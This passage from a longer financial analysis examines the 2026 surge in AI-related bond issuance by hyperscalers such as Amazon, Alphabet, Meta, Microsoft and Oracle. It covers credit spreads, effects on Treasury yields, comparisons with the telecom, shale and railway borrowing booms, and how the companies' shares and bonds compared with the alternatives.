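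Karoui's team built a portfolio of the two companies' euro bonds, weighting the companies equally, and another of their dollar bonds with matching duration. It then tracked the change in each portfolio's spread from March to early August. Both spreads widened in the spring and later recovered, but the euro bonds generally did better. The gap between the two portfolios had narrowed slightly by the time Advisor Perspectives (2026) republished the study, but it was still near its widest in several months.

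Karoui concludes that dollar investors had grown tired of buying hyperscaler bonds. This is some of the best evidence for Vanjani's fourth premise, because a general fear of AI can't easily explain why the same company's bonds did worse in one currency than in the other.

This isn't a true experiment, however, because Amazon and Alphabet chose how much to sell in each market, and presumably sold more euro bonds when European lenders offered good terms. European investors may also have wanted these companies' bonds for their high ratings, or because they owned so few of them. The euro market is also much smaller than the dollar market, so €22 billion is a proportionally larger addition there.

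Karoui also finds that euro investment-grade bonds in general did modestly better than dollar ones in 2026, even after leaving hyperscalers out of the dollar index. This is a more serious problem, because some of the gap between Amazon's euro and dollar bonds may have nothing to do with Amazon. A stricter test would subtract the general gap between the two markets from Amazon's gap.

On the other hand, the test could understate the effect of supply, because many large investors can buy in either currency. If some of them sold Amazon's euro bonds to buy its cheaper dollar bonds, they would have shifted some of the pressure onto the euro bonds and narrowed the gap. The study covers two companies over five months, so it gives good reason to think that supply matters but doesn't show how much of the year's widening supply caused.

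Hyperscalers seem to have reached a similar conclusion about dollar investors. By Brill's figures, about 31% of the bonds they sold this year were in currencies other than the dollar. Karoui thinks they did this largely because investors limit how much they lend to each borrower, and a company can get around those limits by selling to investors who don't own its bonds yet. TwentyFour reports that Alphabet's £1 billion 100-year bond, sold in February, drew £9.5 billion of orders.

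Demand was still strong in November. Meta's first euro bonds drew a record €53 billion of orders for €9 billion of debt, according to Rijo's *Meta borrows €9bn in euros, at up to 6.4% until 2065* (2026). AsiaOne's *Alphabet's debut Hong Kong, Singapore bond sales draw about $6.4b* (2026) reports that Alphabet's first bonds in Hong Kong and Singapore dollars drew about US$5 billion of orders within hours, although some came from the banks arranging the sale.

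Large order books exaggerate demand because investors often ask for more bonds than they want, expecting to receive only part of their order. Orders also depend on how much the borrower pays. Meta attracted €53 billion of orders while paying up to 6.4%, at spreads about 1.4 times those Alphabet paid that week. The market could clearly absorb Meta's bonds at those rates.

### One market, two prices

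By September, buyers were demanding wider spreads from AI companies than from other highly rated borrowers. KSL's story puts the average spread at about 115 basis points for AI-related bonds and 78 for the investment-grade market overall. Russell Brownback of BlackRock, the world's largest fund manager, said some double-A borrowers were paying spreads closer to those of triple-B companies.

Reuters compares Alphabet's bond sale in August, when the company had to offer a large concession, with a sale in September by the insurance broker Aon. Aon raised $13.5 billion for a takeover and received $65 billion of orders, which let it cut the spread on its thirty-year bonds by 35 basis points during the sale. Alphabet has one of the highest credit ratings of any company, but Aon had sold less debt and investors expected it to sell less in future.

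Lon Erickson of the fund manager Thornburg gave Reuters the supply explanation: "Investors are only able to digest so much, so fast." He noted that Meta and Alphabet, despite their strong finances, had consistently paid more to borrow than companies with similar ratings.

Alphabet differs from Aon not only in its supply of bonds but also in how uncertain its investment returns are. Colby Stilson of Brown Advisory told Reuters that the firm was choosy about hyperscaler debt partly because nobody could see what return the companies would make on their investment. A poor return wouldn't make Alphabet default, but it could lead to more borrowing and a lower rating. Worries about returns and supply are hard to separate, because a company whose data centres don't earn enough cash has to sell more bonds.

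Erickson said that many investors would rather wait to buy hyperscaler bonds until spreads widen further, which is also Invesco's plan. By holding back, they make current spreads wider, but they are also ready to buy if prices fall, so a steep drop might not last long.

### Have AI bonds devoured the credit markets?

To "devour" the credit markets, AI bonds would have to take so much of the available money that other companies couldn't borrow or had to pay much higher spreads. There is little sign of this so far.

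American companies sold $1.9 trillion of bonds in the first eight months of 2026, about 30%, or roughly $435 billion, more than a year earlier. Hyperscalers sold about $160 billion of dollar-denominated bonds by the end of September. Even if they had sold none in the same months of 2025, they would account for little more than a third of the increase, and other companies for the rest.

They also borrowed cheaply, with the average investment-grade spread still in the high 70s of basis points at the end of November.

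The hyperscalers' weight in the index is still too small to move its average spread much. If they make up 5% of the index and pay 115 basis points, and the whole index averages 78, then the other companies pay about 76, and the hyperscalers raise the average by only about 2 basis points. At a weight of 20%, the same gap between the two groups would raise it by about 8.

Buyers have kept spreads low because they care about the total yield as well as the spread. Treasury yields are high, so an ordinary corporate bond offers a good income even at a low spread, according to BNY's *Hyperscaler credit* (2026). Brill adds that investment-grade yields are near the 80th percentile of their ten-year range. If Treasury yields fell, this demand might weaken, leaving fewer eager buyers for AI debt.

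Interest payments also give bondholders money to buy new bonds. If $7.4 trillion of bonds pay an average coupon of 4.5%, their owners receive about $330 billion a year, which many of them put straight back into bonds. That is more than the value of the bonds hyperscalers have sold this year in all currencies. But other companies and governments want that money too, and BNP Paribas expects net sales of all kinds of bonds to reach a record $3.7 trillion in 2027.

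There is some evidence that hyperscalers are crowding out other borrowers in thirty-year bonds. Karoui calculates that, excluding hyperscalers, these bonds made up less than 10% of investment-grade sales by late May, the smallest share since the pandemic. Hyperscalers may have used up insurers' and pension funds' demand for long bonds. But other companies may not want to pay today's high interest rates for thirty years, and the shortage of their long bonds has helped keep the prices of those bonds up.

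Average spreads have been calm, but individual bonds have moved more. Karoui measures the share of the dollar market whose spreads widened by at least 30 basis points more than the index over two months. That share reached nearly 6% in late July, a level last seen after President Trump's tariff announcements in April 2025, then fell to about 3% in early August. The equivalent share for the euro market hardly moved.

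BNP Paribas, one of the gloomier banks, says credit markets are going from "bond scarcity to bond abundance", but it expected dollar investment-grade spreads to widen by only seven basis points by the end of 2026. A widening of that size would lower the price of a bond with a duration of 7 by about half a percent, and the spread the holder earns over a year would more than make up for the loss.

The $420 billion that Goldman Sachs expects in 2027 would be harder for the market to absorb. Bankers thought total investment-grade sales might pass $2 trillion for the first time in 2026, according to the story on Euronext's site. If the total were about the same in 2027 and hyperscalers sold all $420 billion in dollars, their bonds would make up around a fifth of it, up from 11% in the first seven months of 2026. The effect on other borrowers could be considerably larger than it has been so far,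 unless banks and other companies sell fewer bonds or the hyperscalers do more of their borrowing abroad.

MSCI argues that wider spreads and the banks' limits could also restrain hyperscalers' future bond sales. That could protect the rest of the market, but only after the owners of hyperscaler bonds had taken losses.

### Does AI debt raise Treasury yields?

AI borrowing could also affect the much larger Treasury market. Investors who buy long bonds take on the risk that interest rates will rise, and they want to be paid for it, which economists call the term premium. If companies sell many long bonds, investors have to carry more interest-rate risk and may ask for a higher premium on all long bonds, including the government's.

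De Vere, Ramaswamy and Searls at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas estimated the size of this effect in February, in *How AI debt financing impacts duration supply and interest rates*. They used a typical forecast of $300 billion of AI-related bonds for 2026. Because many of these bonds are very long, they calculated that investors would take on as much interest-rate risk as they would by buying up to $360 billion of ten-year bonds. That is about an eighth of the risk that the US Treasury adds by selling debt. By June, Ramaswamy put the share at roughly 15% and called this "a huge number", according to BNN Bloomberg (2026).

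De Vere and colleagues describe two less obvious ways AI debt can have this effect. In one, data centre owners borrow from private lenders, usually at a floating interest rate, and many use a contract called a swap to exchange it for a fixed one. The other party to the swap then carries the interest-rate risk, as a buyer would if the owner had sold a long bond.

Hyperscaler bonds can also add interest-rate risk by replacing bank bonds. When a bank sells a fixed-rate bond, it usually does the opposite swap, which takes interest-rate risk back out of the market, but hyperscalers generally don't. If an Amazon bond replaces a bank's bond, investors are left with more interest-rate risk even though the total amount of corporate debt stays the same.

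AMRO economists Leilei Lu and Fan (Dora) Xia looked for the effect in daily prices from January 2023 to October 2026. They compared days when one of the five companies announced a bond sale with all other days, leaving out two sales that coincided with major economic news. Over the remaining 14 sales, the ten-year Treasury yield rose by about 3.8 basis points more on announcement days. The term premium accounted for about 2.5 of those basis points, while expected inflation and expected short-term interest rates showed no clear change. This pattern is consistent with investors reacting to the supply of long bonds.

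Lu and Xia note, though, that recent BIS research suggests the yield change on the day of an announcement is short-lived. Before a bond sale, companies and their banks often sell Treasuries to protect themselves against a rise in yields, then buy them back afterwards, which could move prices for a day or two. Companies also choose when to sell, and may prefer days when investors are confident and Treasury yields are rising anyway. This is hard to rule out with only 14 sales.

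Even if the effect is permanent, it is too small to explain most of the rise in Treasury yields. Fourteen rises of 3.8 basis points add up to about 0.53 percentage points over nearly four years. The ten-year yield rose by 1.16 points between mid-January and early October 2026 alone. But Lu and Xia warn that their method could miss part of the effect, because investors expect many large sales before the companies announce them.

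Karoui argues that AI had little to do with the rise in yields in the spring. The ten-year yield rose about 51 basis points between 27 February, the last business day before the Iran conflict, and late May. According to the model Karoui uses, investors' expectations about the Federal Reserve's interest rates accounted for 38 of those points, and the term premium for only 13. AI borrowing would mostly affect the term premium, as would government deficits and anything else that makes long bonds less attractive.

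That calculation stops in May, before much of the rise in yields. Wealth Professional's *AI just sold more bonds in eight months* (2026) reports that thirty-year yields after inflation were around 3% by August, close to their highest in 18 years. Robertson's *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* links the rise in several countries to borrowing by both AI companies and governments. The timing fits that explanation, but governments were borrowing far more than the hyperscalers.

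According to MSCI, the effect on Treasuries might fade as hyperscalers' spreads grow, because their bonds become less like Treasuries and compete with them less directly. When Microsoft's bonds paid almost the same as Treasuries, an investor could easily swap one for the other.

AI borrowing has probably pushed Treasury yields up somewhat, but by much less than changes in interest-rate expectations have. That effect isn't a good reason to avoid hyperscaler bonds in particular, because an investor who sold Alphabet's bonds in January and bought Treasuries of the same duration would have lost just as much from the rise in Treasury yields.

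## Do past borrowing booms support the warning?

Vanjani's fifth premise is that lenders have regretted booms in which one sector's debt grew very fast. The column cites telecom companies in the early 2000s, home builders in the mid-2000s, and oil and gas producers after 2014. These cases are good evidence that a sector's bonds can do badly after such a boom. They are much weaker evidence that strong companies will default, because many of the borrowers that failed were already risky when they borrowed. The exception is WorldCom, an American phone company that had an A- rating not long before it defaulted.

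### How the telecom boom went wrong

In the five years after the US Telecommunications Act of 1996, telecom companies invested more than $500 billion in fibre-optic cable, switches and wireless networks, according to Quartz (2026). They borrowed most of the money and sold more than $500 billion of bonds in the United States between 1996 and 2001.

The telecom companies' forecasts relied on a claim, partly traceable to WorldCom, that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, when it was doubling about once a year. Over three years, traffic would grow almost 2,000-fold at the claimed rate but only eightfold at the actual one. Demand for the networks increased enormously, but the companies had built for far more.

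Equipment makers made the problem worse by lending customers the money to buy their equipment, so demand looked stronger than it was. PIMCO sees something similar in AI, where suppliers and large customers help finance each other through prepayments and purchase commitments.

The worst year for lenders was 2002. *Defaults and Returns on High Yield Bonds* (Altman and Bana, 2003) reports $96.9 billion of defaults on American and Canadian junk bonds that year, or 12.8% of the market. Telecom and other communications companies accounted for 52% of the total, and their defaulted bonds were worth an average of 16.6 cents on the dollar. Moody's measure of junk defaults, which Quartz cites, peaked in 2001 at 9.98%. It counts companies instead of dollars, so a default by a giant like WorldCom affects it no more than a small company's does.

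Europe's junk market was smaller and did even worse. About 40% of it defaulted in 2002, and telecoms accounted for over 90% of those defaults. In 2001, the rating agency Fitch put recoveries at 6 cents on the dollar in Europe, against 36 cents in the United States, according to ThinkAdvisor (2001).

These default rates cover all junk bonds, but a rough estimate is possible for telecoms alone. Telecoms also made up about half of defaulted dollars in 2001, so around $83 billion of their bonds defaulted in two years, about a sixth of the $500 billion they had sold since 1996. If lenders recovered 16.6 cents on the dollar, they lost about 14% of what they had lent. The estimate leaves out defaults in other years, and some of the defaulted bonds were sold before 1996 or came from cable companies. Still, it suggests that most telecom bonds did not default in the two worst years of the bust.

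The bonds that failed were often weak from the start. Investment Executive reported that Moody's blamed the 2002 defaults on the "unprecedented issuance volume of very risky speculative-grade securities in the late 1990s", slow economic growth and accounting scandals. The four strongest hyperscalers have high ratings and little debt, so those losses are a poor guide to their risk.

### WorldCom and the limits of credit ratings

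WorldCom's default is a strong reason not to be reassured by those ratings. Altman and Bana trace the company's fall from A-, four steps above junk, to BBB and then to junk in May 2002. Two months later it defaulted on about $30 billion of bonds. CFO reported that Moody's put the amount at over $23 billion, which was still the largest default in history at the time.

Investors who had bought the bonds at 40 cents on the dollar a few months earlier, presumably thinking they were cheap, then held bonds worth 12 to 14 cents. Quartz reports that lenders who waited for the bankruptcy to finish received 35.7 cents, paid in bonds and shares of the reorganised company, MCI.

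Altman and Bana think WorldCom looked like a junk borrower long before the agencies downgraded it. But they concede it didn't look about to fail, even after the fraud in its accounts came out. In their view, it went bankrupt because it lost credibility and could no longer refinance its debts. A careful lender could have seen that the rating was too high and still been surprised by the default.

WorldCom fraudulently recorded billions of dollars of ordinary running costs as capital expenditure, which raised its reported EBITDA. Free cash flow was harder to inflate this way because it subtracts both kinds of spending. Nothing suggests that the hyperscalers have done the same, but WorldCom is a good reason not to rely on Vanjani's leverage ratios alone.

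WorldCom was one of thirteen companies that defaulted in 2002 after being rated investment grade when they sold the bonds. Together they accounted for 44% of the dollar value of that year's defaults. About $220 billion of bonds dropped from investment grade to junk in 2001 and 2002. Investors call borrowers downgraded this way fallen angels.

Most fallen angels don't default soon afterwards. From 1985 to 2002, an average of 4.2% of them defaulted each year, slightly less than the 5.2% for companies that had been junk borrowers from the start. The rate depended heavily on how far they had fallen:

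| Fallen angel's rating | Average yearly default rate, 1985–2002 |
|---|---|
| BB | 1.2% |
| B | 7.0% |
| CCC | 10.2% |

This is the most useful historical figure for Oracle, which S&P rates one step above junk. If Oracle were downgraded to BB+, its chance of default over the following year would be about 1%, based on the average. But the rate can be much higher in a bad year. In 2002, about 20% of fallen-angel debt defaulted, or 8.5% excluding WorldCom.

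Unlike WorldCom, every hyperscaler except Oracle can pay its debts without new lenders. Quartz compares Oracle to "the telecoms of old".

### Telecoms that lost their ratings but kept paying

Europe's big phone companies are a closer match for Alphabet or Meta than WorldCom is. Phil Strano of the Australian fund manager Yarra Capital makes this comparison in Firstlinks' *AI's debt binge draws European telco parallels* (December 2025). Deutsche Telekom, France Telecom, British Telecom and Vodafone started with credit ratings similar to the hyperscalers'. In 2000 they borrowed to pay European governments more than $100 billion for 3G mobile network licences, which earned less than the companies had hoped.

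Deutsche Telekom's rating fell from AA- in 2000 to BBB+ in 2004, and was still BBB+ about twenty years later. The company kept paying its lenders, but in 2002 the yearly price of insuring its debt against default reached 4% of the amount insured, and its bondholders had large mark-to-market losses.

An approximation in Greenwood and Hanson (2013), in *Issuer Quality and Corporate Bond Returns*, helps to compare those losses with the losses from defaults. If *p* is the share of bonds that default in a year, *L* the share of the money lost on those bonds, *s* the starting spread, *w* the rise in the spread and *D* the duration, then

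$$\text{excess return}\approx(1-p)\,(s-D\,w)-p\,L$$

For the junk market in 2002, *p* was 12.8% and *L* about 75%, so defaults alone cost investors nearly 10%. For Deutsche Telekom, *p* was zero because the company never defaulted. But if its bonds had a duration of 7 and their spread rose from half a point to four points, in line with the price of default insurance, their excess return was about −24%. The formula exaggerates very large falls a little, and the starting spread is a guess, but an investor who had to sell that year could clearly have done very badly.

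Strano expected the hyperscalers' ratings to slide towards single A, or even BBB. That hasn't happened to the four strongest, although Meta's outlook at S&P is now negative. His more specific complaint, about the price of Meta's bonds, has held up very well. Meta had just sold thirty-year bonds at 0.98 percentage points over Treasuries, and Strano could not find "any coherent argument" for buying them at that price. In November 2026, Meta had to offer 2.2 points over Treasuries on new thirty-year bonds. At a duration of 12, a rise of that size lowers the value of the older bonds by almost 15% relative to Treasuries, against about one point of extra income over the year. Meta's lenders have therefore already been through a smaller version of Deutsche Telekom's bust, even though Meta has kept its double-A rating and hasn't been downgraded.

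### Bank of America's comparison with 1998

On 11 December 2025, analysts at Bank of America wrote that hyperscalers looked "eerily similar to early-stage Telcos of '98". *Bond Markets Flash Warning About AI Bubble Risk* (Wirz, 2025) reports their finding that telecom bonds sold off months before share prices fell sharply.

Oracle had just disclosed much higher spending than investors expected. The day after the analysts' report, the spread on its bonds due in 2055 rose by 0.20 percentage points to 2.11 points. The spread had been about 1.20 points when Oracle sold the bonds in September. Bonds of CoreWeave, a smaller company that rents out AI chips, yielded about 8 percentage points more than Treasuries.

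Bond investors might well notice trouble earlier than shareholders. When a company needs to borrow more than expected, that is immediately bad news for its existing lenders, while shareholders may still hope that the spending pays off. But a single boom can't establish how reliable a bond sell-off is as a warning. Corporate bonds also sold off in the autumn of 1998, after Russia defaulted on its debt, but technology shares then rose for well over a year, so anyone who took the sell-off as a warning about shares was very early.

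Telecom bondholders had losses on paper before shareholders did, but WorldCom's bondholders recovered over a third of their money, while its shareholders got nothing. The comparison with telecom is therefore a reason to worry about both bonds and shares, and offers little support for Vanjani's advice to own the shares instead.

As Wirz reports it, the comparison covers market prices but not the borrowers' financial strength. A week later, the same bank said the companies generated enough cash relative to their debt to borrow more, according to *AI hyperscalers have room for ‘elevated debt issuance’* (Ma, 2025).

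PIMCO calls the telecom parallel "useful, but incomplete". It finds that hyperscalers' capital expenditure, measured against the companies' starting assets, is on course to grow faster than telecoms' did in the late 1990s, but is lower relative to cash from operations. PIMCO also finds that the hyperscalers' share of the bond market had risen less by May 2026 than telecoms' share did during their boom. On that measure, Vanjani's premise was more a warning about future borrowing than a description of borrowing at the time.

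The wider economy may have less room for mistakes this time. Bank of America Institute (2026) calculates that American business investment is already 17.7% of GDP. Earlier booms began with investment at a lower share of GDP.

### Home builders and shale producers

Vanjani deals with the other two cases very briefly, and gives no default or recovery rate for either.

In the energy boom, investors lent billions to oil and gas companies at low interest rates, and energy took up a growing share of the junk-bond market. The price of oil then fell from more than $100 a barrel in mid-2014 to less than $30 in early 2016, partly because the boom's new wells had added so much supply. People were still buying oil, but many producers couldn't repay their debts at that price.

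AI companies could run into the same problem if they build so much computing capacity that its price collapses. Michael Hartnett of Bank of America noted that semiconductor prices were still rising in October 2026, whereas freight rates fell by about 5% a year during the nineteenth-century railway boom.

The energy bust also hurt investment-grade lenders, mainly through downgrades. Advisor Perspectives' *Tech Cowboys, Slow Your Credit Binge. But Don’t Stop* (2025) describes a J.P. Morgan review that found that many energy companies were downgraded from investment grade to junk after the oil price crash, and that credit spreads jumped as a result. These downgrades are more relevant to Oracle than the junk defaults Vanjani emphasises.

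The builders are the weakest of the three examples. After house prices fell, some smaller companies, such as TOUSA and WCI Communities, went bankrupt in 2008. Larger ones, such as Lennar and D.R. Horton, lost their investment-grade ratings but kept paying their debts. The builders' own bonds were also a small part of what went wrong, so the example offers little support for a warning about corporate bonds. Greenwood and Hanson point out that much of the lending boom of 2004 to 2007, and much of the decline in borrowers' quality, was in home mortgages and the investments that banks built from them.

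### Booms that repaid their lenders

Someone looking for a warning will naturally remember booms that failed, and all three of Vanjani's examples did. Rebecca Patterson makes a similar complaint in *Could the AI Debt Problem Create the Next Financial Crisis?*, a podcast with Mallaby, about Wall Street's comparisons of AI with the fibre boom and with the debts that preceded the 2008 crisis. She says analysts "grasp at anything that feels at all analogous".

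J.P. Morgan reviewed three waves of investment-grade borrowing: the shale boom of 2014 and 2015, a round of telecom mergers in 2017, and more recent takeovers in healthcare. The bank concluded that only the shale boom ended badly, whereas all three booms on Vanjani's list did.

The two successes may make the hyperscalers' chances look better than they are, though. A company that borrows for a takeover gets an existing business with customers and income. It may pay too much, but it doesn't usually add capacity to the industry. Hyperscalers are borrowing to build new capacity, as telecoms and shale producers did before the extra supply drove down the price of what they sold.

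Railways were also built with borrowed money, and the results were discouraging. According to Hartnett, American track doubled from 35,000 to 70,000 miles between 1861 and 1872. The bank Jay Cooke & Company failed in 1873, and about 115 railway companies went bankrupt within a year. A second boom ended in 1881 with too many lines and falling freight rates. PIMCO concludes that investors often lost money on railways even though the technology transformed the economy.

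The record looks much worse for Vanjani's critics if only construction booms count. But there are only a handful of these cases, and people remember them because they were dramatic.

Moody's records suggest that the most extreme busts are rare. Telecoms accounted for more than half of the dollar value of defaults in 2002, and no sector had dominated defaults to that extent for over thirty years, CFO reports. The earlier case was in 1970, when 83% of the companies that defaulted were in transport. But a sector can give its lenders poor returns without a collapse on that scale.

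### What eighty years of bond returns show

Greenwood and Hanson provide more systematic evidence. They studied whether the kind of company that borrows in a given year predicts how corporate bonds perform afterwards.

For each year from 1962 to 2008, they sorted American companies into ten groups by risk of default, which they estimated with a version of Merton's model. They then compared the companies whose debt had grown most with those whose debt had grown least or shrunk:

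$$\text{ISS}=\text{average risk group of heavy borrowers}-\text{average risk group of light borrowers}$$

An ISS of 1 means the heavy borrowers are, on average, one risk group higher. A high value means risky companies can borrow easily, often because lenders have become too relaxed.

Bonds did worse after years with a high ISS. The table shows how a typical rise in ISS (one standard deviation, or 0.47 of a group) affected bonds' excess return over the next year.

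| Type of bond | Change in the next year's excess return |
|---|---|
| High-yield | −4.5 percentage points |
| BBB | −2.5 points |
| AAA | −1.1 points |

A simpler measure, the share of new bonds with junk ratings, gave similar results for 1926 to 2008.

These are large effects for a market where a year's extra income is often less than one percentage point. The measure explains 12% of the variation in high-yield excess returns over one year and 29% over three. In 14 of the years since 1962, it predicted clearly negative excess returns over the next three years, and they were negative in 13 of those cases. The three-year periods overlap and the bad years cluster in a few booms, so this record is weaker evidence than 14 independent cases would be.

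Vanjani worries about how much the hyperscalers borrow, but Greenwood and Hanson find that who borrows matters more. They compared debt growth at the safest and riskiest fifths of companies. An unusually large increase among the safest was followed by high-yield excess returns that were 3.5 percentage points lower over the next two years, compared with 7.1 points lower after the same increase among the riskiest. When Greenwood and Hanson included both groups in one calculation, only the risky companies' borrowing still clearly predicted returns.

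This is fairly reassuring about the bond market as a whole, because most of the hyperscalers are among the safest borrowers. It is less informative about the hyperscalers' own bonds, because the paper's measure counts each company once, regardless of size, so borrowing by five companies, however large, would barely change it. The paper also uses the measure to predict returns on broad groups of bonds, not on those of a single company such as Meta. A direct test of Vanjani's premise would follow every sector whose share of the bond market rose quickly and record what its lenders earned.

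Greenwood and Hanson can't say for certain why lenders do badly after these booms. Investors may rationally accept lower returns in good times, but that can't be the whole explanation. Rational investors shouldn't buy risky bonds that they expect to do worse than Treasuries, and the data point to that result too often. Another possibility is that after several years with few defaults, lenders start to assume that defaults will stay rare. The evidence fits this quite well, since risky companies borrow more after such years.

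A borrowing boom can make defaults look rare. Suppose 4 out of 100 bonds default each year. If companies sell another 100 bonds, and new bonds rarely default in their first year, the default rate falls to about 2% even though no borrower has become safer. The investor Seth Klarman argued that this happened with junk bonds in the 1980s and led investors to underestimate later defaults, according to Greenwood and Hanson.

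Even Oracle has no history of default, as Vanjani notes, but much of the hyperscalers' debt is less than two years old, so there has been little time for defaults. From 1989 to 2002, only about 41% of junk-bond defaults happened within three years of the bond's sale, according to Altman and Bana.

Robert Cohen of DoubleLine made a more careful argument than the one the column bases on its three examples. In November 2025, he told the Reuters journalist Barbuscia that data centre borrowing could mean "a significant re-levering in a new sector". He worried that a large, unproven sector would make investment-grade bonds riskier overall, and thought it was unclear how all the new capacity would be used. He also said that the corporate bond market was in good shape and that the danger was not imminent. He was cautious about buying more of the companies' debt, but did not predict that they would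 default.

Cohen's caution would have served a bond fund well. None of the five companies has defaulted since, but technology bonds' relative returns were reported in October 2026 to be at a 30-year low, lower than in the dot-com crash.

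## Returns on the shares, the bonds and the suggested alternatives

Vanjani's sixth premise is that investors can find better bonds elsewhere, and that those enthusiastic about AI should own shares. In 2026 the advice about bonds worked better than the advice about shares. Hyperscaler bonds underperformed Treasuries and other corporate bonds, but the five companies' shares lost about 8% on average by November, while the S&P 500 gained about 8%.

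### One company behind the 23% gain

The column's evidence for shares is their performance in 2025, when an equal-weight basket of the five (the same amount of money in each) gained 23% and the S&P 500 gained 16%. *Which Magnificent 7 Stock Had the Best Year in 2025?*, an Investing.com article on seven very large technology companies, gives the gains for four of them: 64.8% for Alphabet, 14.7% for Microsoft, 12.7% for Meta and 5.2% for Amazon. Oracle isn't one of the seven, but five gains that average 23% have to add up to 115%, so Oracle's was about

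$$5\times23-(64.8+14.7+12.7+5.2)=17.6\%$$

This could be off by two or three points, because the 23% is a rounded figure.

The median gain was Microsoft's 14.7%, slightly less than the S&P 500's. The four companies other than Alphabet gained an average of about 12.6%, which also trailed the index. Including Alphabet raises the average well above the index.

The column doesn't mention that bonds also had a good year in 2025. Investment-grade corporate bonds returned more than 7.5% and beat Treasuries for the third year in a row, according to Breckinridge Capital Advisors' *Investment Review and Outlook*. Treasuries returned 6.3%, according to National Mortgage News' *Treasuries gain most since 2020 amid tariff chaos, Fed rate cuts*.

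A gap of 15 points between shares and bonds is very weak evidence of how hyperscaler bonds would do the next year. If anything, higher share prices help lenders, because they make it easier for a company to raise money by selling shares. Someone who read the column in January also had to pay a share price that already included the 2025 gain. Alphabet's shares then cost about 28 times expected earnings, compared with a five-year average of 20, and analysts' average price target implied a rise of just 3.9% for the year, as Fortune (2026) reported. Alphabet's shares have fallen since, while Amazon's, the weakest of the five in 2025, have done best in 2026.

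### The shares in 2026

Most of the 2026 figures in the table come from Ehsan's *Amazon Won November Among the Magnificent 7 Stocks. Nvidia Lost 25%* (2026). Microsoft's figure is the change in its share price from the end of 2025, when it was $483.62 according to Motley Fool Australia's *Here's how the US Magnificent Seven stocks performed in 2025* (2026), to 30 November. None of the figures include dividends.

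| | 2025 | 2026 to 30 November | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | +5.2% | +12.1% | +18% |
| Microsoft | +14.7% | +0.7% | +16% |
| Alphabet | +64.8% | −5.7% | +55% |
| Meta | +12.7% | About −15% | About −4% |
| Oracle | About +18% | About −33% | About −22% |
| Equal-weight basket | +23% | About −8% | About +13% |
| S&P 500 | +16% | About +8% | About +26% |

The figures for Meta and Oracle are estimates for early November. Meta was worth about $1.4 trillion then, down from roughly $1.65 trillion at the end of 2025. Oracle sold new shares at $116, 11.2% below the last close, so that close was about $131. Oracle's shares had ended 2024 at about $167 and 2025 at about $196. The S&P 500 figure uses the index's level in early December, about 7,386.

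Of the five, only Amazon beat the S&P 500 in 2026. Only Alphabet beat it over the two years combined, and the basket gained about half as much as the index. On 18 November, Eastmoney's *美股“七巨头”神话破灭？* (2026) reported that only Alphabet and Apple, of the big seven, had beaten the index since the start of 2025.

Poor profits don't explain this. In the second quarter, Microsoft's income rose 31% from a year earlier and Google's profits rose 300%, according to Dow Jones. A rise as large as Google's probably includes gains on investments. A company can do very well and still disappoint investors who already expected that when they bought its shares.

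The results also depend on which shares count as AI shares. Nvidia, which designs most of the chips in these data centres, is arguably a more direct investment in the buildout than Amazon. Its shares gained 38.9% in 2025, then fell about 18%, from $186.50 to $152.55, by the end of November 2026.

### The falls in October and November

At the end of September, Alphabet's shares were still up about 10% for the year. They fell 18.7% in October, and Meta's fell 15.2%.

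On 16 October the Nasdaq, an index with many technology companies, was down 2.4% in afternoon trading and the S&P 500 was down 1.2%. CBS News' *Tech stocks tumble as AI debt fears rattle Wall Street* gives worries about the heavy debts behind AI data centres as a main cause of the fall. The worst-hit companies included CoreWeave and others that rent out computing power and borrow to pay for much of it.

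Two weeks later, the companies' quarterly results renewed the worry. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, now expected to spend as much as $828 billion combined on capital projects in 2026. That total excludes Oracle. All five except Microsoft had negative free cash flow in the third quarter. On 30 October the Nasdaq fell 2.9%, the S&P 500 fell 1.8%, and the companies in the Nasdaq 100 lost more than $1 trillion of market value. AI spending was only part of the reason, since the chipmaker Intel had also given a poor forecast. S&P gave Meta's credit rating a negative outlook the same day.

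The largest fall, on 5 November, came instead from the US midterm elections two days earlier, when voters backed candidates and ballot measures that sought to limit the construction of data centres. By midday the Nasdaq was down 5.2%, or more than $3 trillion, its biggest daily drop since April 2025, according to *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid* (Oreskovic, 2026). Nvidia was down 8%, and the chipmakers Micron and AMD about 14% each. The hyperscalers fell much less, with Microsoft down 2.8% and Meta 3.4%.

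News like this can be bad for shareholders and good for bondholders. If a company can't build a data centre, its shareholders lose any profit it would have earned. Its existing lenders lose nothing, because they were never going to share in that profit, and the company has less reason to sell more bonds. Dan Ives, an analyst who is usually optimistic about technology shares, now expects growth in the industry's capital spending to peak in 2027 instead of 2028 or 2029. The benefit to lenders won't come quickly, though, because Ives still expects the companies to spend well over $1 trillion in 2027, and Meta's president, Dina Powell McCormick, said that every hyperscaler was considering building outside the United States.

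The shares recovered part of their losses in late November. Alphabet gained 7.4% on the last trading day of the month, turning a small November loss into a 5.5% gain. Amazon rose 7.7% over the month and Meta 3%, but Microsoft fell 6.7%, its worst November since 2012. Even after a big rally on 23 November, the Nasdaq was barely above its lows from the start of the month, according to Mortgage News Daily's *Respectable Resilience Despite Big Stock Rally* (2026).

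### What the bonds returned

The five ten-year yields in the column average 4.86%. By August, the average yield on hyperscaler bonds due in 2035 was 5.7%. The table shows the estimated return, based on those yields, for a buyer who bought in mid-January and held until 20 August. For comparison, it includes a Treasury and an ordinary corporate bond whose spread stayed at 0.80 percentage points.

| Ten-year bond | Yield in January | Yield in August | Change in price | Interest | Total return |
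|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the five hyperscalers | 4.86% | 5.70% | −6.0% | +2.9% | −3.1% |
| Treasury | 4.17% | 4.65% | −3.6% | +2.5% | −1.1% |
| Corporate bond with a steady spread | 4.97% | 5.45% | −3.5% | +2.9% | −0.6% |

The hyperscaler bonds returned about 2 points less than Treasuries and 2.5 points less than ordinary corporate bonds. But more than half of the rise in their yields came from a rise in Treasury yields, so an investor who followed Vanjani's advice and bought another ten-year bond would probably have lost money too.

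This estimate is rough because the January and August yields come from different samples of bonds. If Oracle has more weight in the August sample, the true loss was smaller. But many investors own longer bonds than these. Hedgeweek's *AI debt boom raises concentration risks for passive bond investors* gives an average duration of 8.4 years for hyperscaler bonds, against 6.4 for Bloomberg's index of American corporate bonds. At a duration of 8.4, the same rise in yields would have cut prices by about 7%, for a total return of roughly −4%.

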